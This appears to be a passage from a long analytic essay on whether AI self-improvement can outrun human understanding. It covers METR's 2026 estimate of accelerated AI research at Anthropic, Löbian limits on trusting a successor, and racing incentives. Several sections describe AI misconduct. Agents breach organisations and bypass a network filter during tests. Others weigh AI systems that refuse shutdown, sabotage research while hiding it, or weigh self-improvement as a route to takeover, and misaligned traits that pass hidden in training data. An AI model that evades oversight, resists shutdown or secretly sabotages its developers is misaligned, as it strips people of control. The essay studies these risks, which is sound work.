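The exponent *r* matters more for whether people could catch up. Suppose again that it takes two years to explain a new system. In the first two years, *A* grows 38-fold if *r* is 1.2, 16-fold if *r* is 1 and 10-fold if *r* is 0.8, so the explanation is out of date in all three cases. But if *r* is 0.8, *A* only slightly more than doubles over the ninth and tenth years. Explanations would then be much less out of date when they arrived, although the systems they described might already be superhuman.

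## What has been measured of the speed-up, and what slows it

The growth models need figures that AI companies seldom publish, such as how fast their methods improve and how much of the research AI does. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records of both. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did until October 2025, mostly because it uses AI in its research.

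### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

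The estimate of a doubling compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR is very unsure of it and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate also covers only "well-specified" tasks, meaning those that a program or language model can grade, as Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

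The growth models do not show whether a shortage of compute, data or ideas would soon end an acceleration. METR found no evidence of a shortage that would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view.

### Turning test scores into a speed

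The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it relies on item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of every test and the capability of every model together. In a simple version, a model with capability *c* passes this share of a test with difficulty *d*:

share = 1 / (1 + e^−(*c* − *d*))

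A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty passes half its tasks, and a model one unit above it passes 73 percent. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the method places tests and models on one scale. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal.

The calculation measures a change of pace by fitting one straight line to the scores before a turning point and another to the scores after it, then dividing the later slope by the earlier. For Anthropic's models since October 2025, METR gets a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user's re-plot of METR's graph, puts the later slope at 29 points a year. The earlier slope would then be about 15 points a year, so Anthropic gained roughly as much in the last year as in the two years before it.

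Other ways of handling the data give other answers.

| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| The same, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Without Anthropic's newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| A one-off jump at Mythos, then a steeper line | 1.63 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

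The 1.7 figure comes from the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training ended between July and October.

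The unreleased models matter a good deal. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that one could still read the public models alone as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The last row of the table is dprkay's attempt to allow for such a jump. It fits the data quite well, but only if the line also gets steeper after the jump.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that the jump came from unusually high training compute, in which case progress might later slow towards its old pace. METR, which had access to Anthropic's compute figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

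METR also lists reasons why the estimate could be too high. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to grade, and METR's study of software maintainers suggested that gains on such tasks can overstate how useful a model has become. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast.

Another difficulty is that few tests remain hard enough to measure improvement well. In the formula above, a model that goes from three to four units above a test's difficulty raises its score from 95 to 98 percent, while the same improvement starting level with the test's difficulty adds 23 points. Most of the information therefore has to come from the hardest tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are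 getting harder to measure.

But the estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### What Anthropic removed, and what it says itself

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version leaves out key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and says the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

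ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a response from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and show other companies how to go faster. He shares many of METR's conclusions.

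METR's assessment is newer than Anthropic's September statement that it had seen no sustained doubling, and uses data from later models. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that the figures in the private version of that report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. A filing for investors came first, on 10 November. In it, Anthropic said that it had met its policy's threshold for a doubling, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and that further reports would follow. Anthropic also admitted in its filings that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Test scores always lag in this way, because a new model takes the tests only after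 the research behind it is over.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Other causes probably mattered more at the beginning. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that extra hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up in late 2025, but could not explain why it has lasted so long. For now, the 80 percent figure is the judgment of people who saw the evidence, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. A direct test would compare similar teams working for months with and without AI, but a company in a race is unlikely to try this.

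Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal polls in October, users of its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the company by the same factor.

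METR (2026) had already criticised one such survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was sceptical even of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, a gain that size would mean that Anthropic would do as well without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour.

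The amount of code is a less subjective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that it still implies a large gain. If a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output in every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about the value of a line may well be wrong, because an agent can easily write 200 lines where a careful engineer would write 50.

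### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also has an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to decide which work counted, so any error in how Claude judges its own role would make the index wrong.

The index does not measure speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Research would therefore double in speed only if the tasks that people lead also went faster, which fits what METR heard at the company.

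Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Claude's share grew at least 26-fold in half a year, but it cannot do so again because it cannot exceed 100 percent, and the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to hand over. In February 2026, Kwa had published a simpler forecasting model, listed among METR's research notes, that put 99 percent automation of AI research at around 2032. The two forecasts differ partly because they extrapolate from different things, and six months of an index based on Claude's own ratings is little data for either date.

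### From a doubling to superintelligence within a year

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws the most dramatic conclusion from METR's report. It argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version of the report.

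Cotra reasons from the rule that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used, so the two growth rates add. Suppose each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If progress becomes twice as fast while compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to grow three times as fast (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If compute had supplied only a third of the earlier progress, the figure would be 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

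Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally:

research output = √(labour × experimental compute)

Without extra compute for experiments, two to three times the output then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep up the new pace. Cotra settles on a speed-up of about ten, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day.

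Cotra points out that this is close to the twelvefold gain in the employees' polls. But the polls are weak evidence, and her figure is very sensitive to the assumption about compute. If output depended on labour to the power of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold increase would take about five times the labour. With a power of 0.3, it would take 39 times the labour, and one might then doubt that AI had caused the doubling.

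In what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation, the acceleration would lead to superintelligence (AI with superhuman capability across nearly all cognitive work) within a year if it compounds. This assumes that better AI will keep speeding up researchers by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining ideas slows them down.

For example, if Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, the next year brings two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead starts at twice the old rate and doubles every four months, the year brings (2 + 4 + 8) / 3, or about 4.7 years. Each doubling requires a better AI to be trained and put to work in time, so generation time sets a limit here too. Estimating a date for superintelligence also requires guessing how many years of progress at the old rate remain.

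METR's estimate cannot show whether the acceleration compounds, because it fits one straight line to everything since October 2025 and so gives a single constant pace, faster than the earlier one. If the acceleration were compounding, the trend since then would keep getting steeper. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again, which would be some evidence of compounding, but one year contains too few models to draw much from them.

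### Whether the feedback is strong enough

The technologist and author Ramez Naam argued in September that the feedback loop would have to be several times stronger than it is to produce an intelligence explosion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he has since examined data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's systems complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's time-horizon tests implied. He thinks machine-graded tests select for tidy problems, whereas real work is messy, even in computer science.

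This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that extrapolate from test results to a fully automated researcher, but it is less of an objection to METR's finding about Anthropic. Naam looks at what AI can finish by itself, and a tool that often fails at long tasks alone can still make its users much faster. His data also comes almost entirely from other companies, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

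In July, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was only about 60 percent as strong as it needed to be to sustain itself. METR's later finding of a doubling does not contradict this estimate. Anthropic also adds staff and compute every year, and AI could double the pace at which they produce results but still be too weak to keep the acceleration going if staff and compute stopped growing.

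Cunningham and colleagues found that research productivity would have to rise 15 percent per point. Over the 29 points that dprkay reads off METR's graph for the past year, that would compound to about 58-fold. Even if all of the twelvefold gain from the employees' polls arrived during that year, it comes to 9 percent per point, about what Cunningham and colleagues had estimated for AI's real effect. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's index does not have quite the same scale as Epoch's, and the polls probably exaggerate. So the new data give no clear reason to raise the July estimate, although progress itself has become much faster.

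### Whether complexity eats the gains

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an early 2026 essay in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. Recursive self-improvement assumes a closed loop that amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction undermines all of these assumptions, and that efficiency losses grow as companies add more agents and compute.

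Part of what slows progress is that agents are good at improving a single metric, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. According to Lambert, over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially in gaining it without making the model worse at everything else. He remembers the excitement about AutoML, software meant to find network designs automatically, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

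He also doubts that thousands of agents can usefully work on one problem. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 good tasks a day. The agents resemble each other, so they tend to propose the same solutions. However good the agents become, people in the company will still argue over who gets the chips.

Lambert builds on the "complexity brake," an older idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who held that further progress becomes harder the closer science comes to understanding intelligence. The passage Lambert quotes supports this with the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has declined since.

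This objection applies more directly than most to an argument about opaque systems, because on this view the lack of understanding itself slows improvement. Lambert says that researchers rely on intuition and on managing complexity. If developers have to understand a system to keep improving it, then progress should slow once they no longer understand it, and the system's capability could not far exceed their understanding.

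Anthropic's records offer a partial test of whether growing complexity slows progress. Its models were more complex in 2026 than in 2024, and AI was changing the company's code faster than people could read it. If complexity had slowed progress strongly, Anthropic should have needed much faster growth in compute to keep up its pace. Instead, its pace on well-specified tasks roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Gains from other sources outweighed any slowdown from complexity.

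Lambert could reply that large losses are already visible. If Cotra is right, it took about ten times the labour to double the pace of progress. But in her calculation, most of that loss comes from compute, which AI labour can only partly replace. The increasing difficulty of ideas only raises the multiple from at most nine to about ten. These are her assumptions, not measurements, so they can't rule out a larger effect of complexity. Anthropic's records of what it spends on running its agents would help, because if complexity were increasingly slowing progress, the same progress would take more and more AI labour. METR had access to those records, but they are not in the public version.

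Two of Lambert's points hold up better. First, the doubling applies to tasks with clear grades, where he expects AI to help most, and there is no comparable figure for broader research judgment. Second, he predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step and warns that the bottom of an S-shaped curve always feels like an exponential, so one fast year fits both his view and Cotra's. But the data count against the stronger claim that progress already depends on people understanding what they build, at least at the level of understanding Anthropic's researchers had in 2026.

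### What the people in the process still do

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR reports that AI working entirely on its own cannot yet produce major advances in the parts of training that matter most, but some researchers told it of "signs of life" which suggest that this could change soon. By Anthropic's own index, Claude did not lead 74 percent of the company's research in August.

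The measured gains come from people working with very capable AI tools. These gains support the claim that AI can do much of the proposing and testing, but they don't show that an unattended loop would progress at the same rate, or at all. People who choose the experiments and read the results can still ask why something worked.

But they have less time to do so. A researcher who produces 12 times as much in the same hours has 40 minutes for what used to take an eight-hour day. AI can summarize each result in that time, but the researcher still has to work out whether the explanation is true. METR set out to measure how fast Anthropic's capabilities grow and how much of the growth is due to AI, and its public figures do not measure how well the researchers understand their own results. Anthropic warns investors in its November filing, which Zinner quotes, that as Claude takes on more of the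 work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" in a way that people may find hard to understand and control.

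## Whether anyone would refuse a step they do not understand

A company that no longer understands how its models improve can still stop improving them. An AI system with its own aims might also refuse to continue if it cannot tell whether its successor would share them. Chalmers thought a decision to stop was the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Premise 5 is that a lack of understanding will not lead to such a decision.

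### A successor that its maker cannot prove sound

An AI that accepts changes only with a proof, as a Gödel machine does, has difficulty when the change is a new version of itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains it with a simple agent.

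The agent has a safe default action and a component that suggests better ones. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the action will do at least as well as the default. Suppose the component suggests handing control to a successor that works the same way but finds better actions. The agent can't check those actions in advance because it doesn't know what they will be. If it could work them all out, it would hardly need the successor. But it can read the successor's code and see that the successor also departs from its default only when it has a proof. The agent then also needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true.

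If the agent and its successor use the same system of logic, *T*, the agent cannot prove that everything its successor proves is true. Such a proof would show that *T* cannot prove 0 = 1, and therefore that *T* contains no contradiction. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Löb also showed that *T* can prove "if *T* proves this statement, the statement is true" only for statements that *T* already proves. The agent therefore cannot rely on its successor's proof of a statement without proving the statement itself, and it has to reject even rewrites that are obviously safe.

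Adding the missing trust as an axiom makes *T* inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the bad decisions that can follow. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some point and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that a later version will, so it concludes that waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so none ever presses the button.

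Another way out is to give the successor a slightly weaker logic. The agent might start with *T*₇, which can prove *T*₆ sound, which can prove *T*₅ sound, and so on down to *T*₀. This works for only seven rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares prefer an endless series of systems, each of which can prove the next sound, but only for limited kinds of claim, such as the claim that the AI does not destroy the world before a given time. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions cruder remedies. A designer could let the successor prove theorems but not act, or let the machine rewrite only certain parts of its own code.

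A loop that keeps changes because of their scores doesn't need such a proof. An AI with aims might require one, but it could also accept a high probability instead. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) likewise finds that the theorem does not seem to stop a system from trusting itself if its estimates rest on arguments weaker than proof and remain open to revision. An AI that is 99 percent confident in its successor can then go ahead without contradicting itself.

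Giving up proofs does not remove every problem. Fallenstein and Soares point to a system that used probabilities instead and had almost the same button problem. Demski and colleagues prove that certain idealised agents would have no reason to modify themselves, but one of the proofs assumes that the agent's individual choices already fit together well, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They also present their results as sketches. For now, an AI trying to be sure of its successor would lack both a usable proof and a well-founded theory of when it could do without one.

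### Why an AI might decline to build its successor

Writers on AI risk have usually assumed that an AI with almost any goal would improve itself, because a more capable system could better achieve that goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues from the same premises that it would not. If superhuman AI endangers people because its aims may conflict with theirs, a more capable successor endangers the AI that builds it for the same reason. Salib, a law professor, refers to an AI's fears and goals, but says these words can be read as describing how such a system would act.

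In his main example, an AI is rewarded in training for making paper clips, which it does by bending metal. It may learn to pursue the bending itself, because it was bending metal whenever it was rewarded. It then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor finds that casting is more efficient and learns to pursue casting. By the measure of the reward, the successor is an improvement, but the first AI has created a stronger rival for the metal it wants to bend.

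Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal in this way. In an experiment that Salib describes, an AI received rewards for opening chests, and each chest took one key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

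The paper-clip AI could copy the reward into its successor, because the reward is a readable piece of code. But the goals it has actually learned are spread across billions of weights that it cannot interpret, so it doesn't know what to copy. Salib's argument therefore applies best to opaque systems. It depends on whether the AI understands itself and its successor, so it would hold even if people understood both and the AI did not.

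One might object that an AI which retrains itself gradually remains the same AI, and could stop as soon as its aims began to drift. Salib replies that once its aims had changed, the new version would want to keep them. To stop in time, the AI would have to predict the change, which it probably could not do without first solving interpretability.

Whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving AI, and giving a successor the aims it wants. In three of the six possible orders, the AI improves itself immediately and without limit. In all three, it learns to control a successor's aims before it recognises the danger. Salib considers these orders unlikely because recognising the danger seems to be a necessary part of learning to control it. He expects the abilities to arrive in the order listed, because most people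 can follow the argument that powerful AI might be dangerous, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody knows how to guarantee a system's aims.

From this he predicts that progress will level off around human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't refute him, because people there still decide what to build next. Even if he is right, the pause would last only until the AI could control its successors' aims. The AI would then understand something important about its successors that people might still not understand.

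Turchin describes the practical side of the same difficulty. A program that rewrites its own code while running may crash, so a careful AI would change a copy and start that instead. This creates two AIs of similar power, which he calls parent and child. The parent has to test whether the child is more capable, is free of bugs, and shares the parent's values, all before the child is strong enough to resist being switched off. If the child passes, the parent has to switch itself off. Either AI might refuse to shut down. If the child is much more capable, the parent can confirm this sooner, but the child is harder to control.

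Turchin also gives a rule for when the gamble is worth taking. In his example, a risk-neutral AI is trying to take over from humanity, but the rule works for any goal. The AI declines to improve itself if

*p*₁ > *p*₂ × *p*₃

where *p*₁ is its chance of success as it is, *p*₂ its chance after extensive self-improvement, and *p*₃ the chance that it survives the improvement. With values of 40, 90 and 40 percent, the right side is 36 percent and the AI stays as it is.

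### Why it might go ahead anyway

A system can take part in an improvement loop without having any aims that a successor could threaten. Salib concedes in a footnote that people might use narrow systems with no awareness of their situation to improve AI. He calls this a serious danger but leaves it out of his argument, which concerns AI that acts rationally towards goals. The argument about opaque systems includes this possibility. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiment, for example, the agents wrote new versions of themselves because they were instructed to. When Conitzer asked an AI system to improve the small model it had trained, it took up the task eagerly, but that model was too weak to threaten it.

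Even an AI with aims may not get to decide whether to improve itself. In the forum discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively*, a commenter responds to arguments like Salib's by saying that once AIs can improve themselves, their makers will have them do it, and that this has in some ways already begun.

The loop would also select against refusal. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a model as AI researchers, and three decline to work on a successor. Those three produce nothing and score lowest, so the company drops them and builds the next generation from the seven that cooperated, without needing to know why the others refused.

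Hidden refusal would be harder to select against. Salib suggests that AIs that feared being replaced could also hold back human researchers by corrupting their data, planting bugs in their code or producing results that lead nowhere. A version that did this carefully could score well enough for its developers to keep it. They would see progress slow, but because the system was opaque, they could not easily tell whether the cause was sabotage or a hard problem. But sabotage takes planning and deception, and it would have to fool every company still making progress.

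An AI might accept some changes that barely affect its aims, such as running the same weights on faster chips. Salib agrees that this is relatively safe for the AI, but objects that it would take many physical actions, perhaps including building a chip factory, which people could notice and stop. This objection is weaker if people are buying the chips for the AI anyway. Salib adds that a system that thinks much faster faces different opportunities and might develop different priorities.

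Whether exact copies are safer still depends on the details of their aim. Two copies can cooperate if both want as many paper clips as possible to exist, but they are competitors if each wants to bend as much metal as possible itself. Salib expects the second kind of aim to be more common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

A competitor or an impending shutdown can also push an AI to take the gamble, because either one lowers *p*₁ in Turchin's rule, the AI's chance of success as it is. If that chance falls from 40 to 20 percent, the gamble becomes the better option at 36 percent. Turchin expects AI to prefer small, safe changes and to make drastic ones only when it is at risk of termination.

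Salib thinks AIs could avoid such a race more easily than people can, because there might be only a few of them at first, they might be able to inspect each other's code, and identical copies could predict each other's choices. But as Salib notes, inspecting code helps only if the AI reading it can interpret it. Two opaque systems could exchange their weights without either learning what the other intends.

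### What passes from one model to the next

Salib's AI cannot copy aims that it cannot read, but some traits pass between models without anyone copying them deliberately. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) took a "teacher" model that preferred owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers want, also passed to students through data that looked harmless.

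Developers often train one model on another's output, after filtering out anything undesirable. *Subliminal Learning* warns that filtering may not help here, because the signals that carry the trait are unrelated to the data's meaning. A person who read every number would find nothing about owls to delete. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) also reports that unwanted traits can persist after developers have filtered the training data.

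This partly helps an AI that wants its aims to survive, because a successor trained on its output might take on aims that neither of them could describe. The risk for people is that a model with bad aims could pass them to its successor through data that no reviewer would object to, and the successor could pass them on again.

The effect occurred only when teacher and student started from the same base model, the general model that developers adapt for particular uses. So it makes inheritance more likely for a retrained version of an existing model than for a successor with a new design, and an AI would have most reason to worry about the new design. The transfer of one trait, a preference for owls, also doesn't show that a whole set of aims would survive, or that any of them would last for many generations.

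### How small risks to the aims add up

If each step independently has a 0.99 probability of preserving a system's aims, the probability that the aims survive 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The table shows how this probability changes with the reliability of each step.

| Chance that one step preserves the aims | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
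| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

For a system's aims to have a 90 percent chance of staying the same over 50 steps, each step must preserve them about 99.8 percent of the time, which allows one failure in 500. This is hard to test, because a developer would usually have to watch hundreds of steps to see a single failure, and would have to recognise it.

The steps may not be independent. If the only risk is a 1 percent chance that the method never works, the aims survive 50 steps with probability 0.99. The risk could also grow, because later systems are more complex and the changes to them may be larger. Aims can shift gradually, so a successor might keep most of its predecessor's aims, and later steps might restore some of those lost.

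Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of reaching its goals without any improvement, and a 0.61 chance that its aims would survive all 50 steps. It should accept the whole series only if a successor that still shared its aims would have more than an 83 percent chance of achieving them. For a single step, the successor's chance has to be only above 50.5 percent. An AI that looked one step ahead might therefore approve each step in a series that it would have rejected as a whole.

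The series would also continue after the aims changed. If step 20 produces a system with different aims, that system decides about step 21 by its own standards and has no reason to restore the old aims. Capability can keep rising throughout, since the loop's test measures performance. Even if people had checked the first system's aims, there would be a 39 percent chance that those aims were gone after 50 steps, and people could not tell from the scores.

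### What made developers stop in 2026

Specialists have tried to say in advance when the next step would be acceptable. At the October 2026 meeting, Conitzer's working group had to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person dropped out because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Some were concrete, such as making computer systems harder to hack, and others were far more demanding, such as deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Conitzer wants people to be able to think clearly about what might happen before they start.

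Companies have paused work for reasons other than not understanding a step. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). In early August, it also said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls.

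A second, broader pause came in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and tool-using work with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

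Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Nearly all of these decisions followed observed misbehaviour. The early August pause is the closest to a refusal based on ignorance, but OpenAI's ignorance was about how much the model could do. The reported reason was never that people could not explain how a model worked. OpenAI's stated condition for resuming training was confidence that it had additional safeguards, not an understanding of why the agent got past the filter. It had also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but still released the model to customers.

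So developers do stop, even when they have to give up a release, and the claim that nobody would ever refuse a step is false. But an incident can trigger a pause only if someone notices it. Companies would see no such incident if the systems in a self-improvement loop behaved well, or hid their misbehaviour, as they became more capable. People who understood the model well enough might have predicted the incident that led to the pause and refused the step earlier.

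OpenAI has also proposed that developers prepare safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Developers would then have to justify starting a run, even if nobody had found a reason to stop it. But nobody can examine or test a model before it exists, so the case would have to rest on smaller models, forecasts, and the security of the place where the model runs. A regulator could accept such evidence even if nobody could explain the model. The proposal would stop opaque self-improvement only if regulators demanded more.

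Anthropic moved the other way in February 2026, when it dropped from its policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Whether Anthropic refuses a step therefore depends partly on how far its competitors have got.

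Employees can refuse too. Conitzer mentions Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His warning reached a wide audience, but one resignation doesn't stop a company that can hire a replacement or give the work to an AI.

Some developers hope to have AI do the checking too, by automating the research meant to keep successors' aims in line with human ones. Conitzer welcomes AI's help but sees a contradiction in automating this research completely. Building the AI that does it would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right without understanding the dangers well. They would give up the power to refuse if they then approved whatever that system recommended, as people tend to do with AI advice they cannot judge.

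### When a rival might start first

Conitzer uses game theory to examine why a party might start recursive self-improvement although it considers the process dangerous. Two players each decide whether to start it or hold back. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1, but a process also causes expected damage *r*, which both players suffer equally, whoever started it. The result depends on whether a second process doubles the expected damage or adds nothing to it, for instance because such processes either always end in disaster or never do. The table shows what one player receives.

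| This player's choice | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | −*r* | 0 |
| Start, if the damage adds up | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Start, if it does not add up | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |

If the damage adds up, starting changes a player's result by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does. With *r* at 1/4, both players start and each gains 1/2. With *r* at 3/4, each still does better by starting, but both end up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if neither started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off, and it arises whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1. With *r* at 3/2, starting hurts a player more than it helps, so neither has a reason to start.

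The last result changes if the damage is the same whether one player starts or both do. With *r* still at 3/2, a player whose rival holds back gets 0 by holding back and −1/2 by starting. If the rival starts, the player gets −3/2 by holding back and −1/2 by starting. Each player's best choice is to do what the other does, so they can settle on either both holding back or both starting. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But if the other tenant's candles will burn the house down anyway, each might as well enjoy some too.

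A company rarely knows what its rival will do. Suppose it thinks the rival will start with probability *q*, and the damage is the same whether one company starts or both do. Its expected payoff is 1 − *r* if it starts and −*qr* if it holds back, so starting is better when *q* is above 1 − 1/*r*. That threshold is one-third when *r* is 3/2 and 80 percent when *r* is 5. Conitzer says most people at the meeting would have put *r* well above 3/2. The more dangerous a company considers the process, the surer it has to be that its rival will start before "they will do it anyway" is a good reason to start too.

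The truth probably lies between the two extremes, as Conitzer says. When the rival is certain to start, starting a second process is worthwhile only if it adds less damage than the benefit of 1. With *r* at 3/2, that limit is two-thirds of the damage from the first process. The added damage may well exceed this if the two companies' systems could fail in different ways, or if the companies would race each other to cut corners. The argument from rivalry would then be wrong even if the rival does start.

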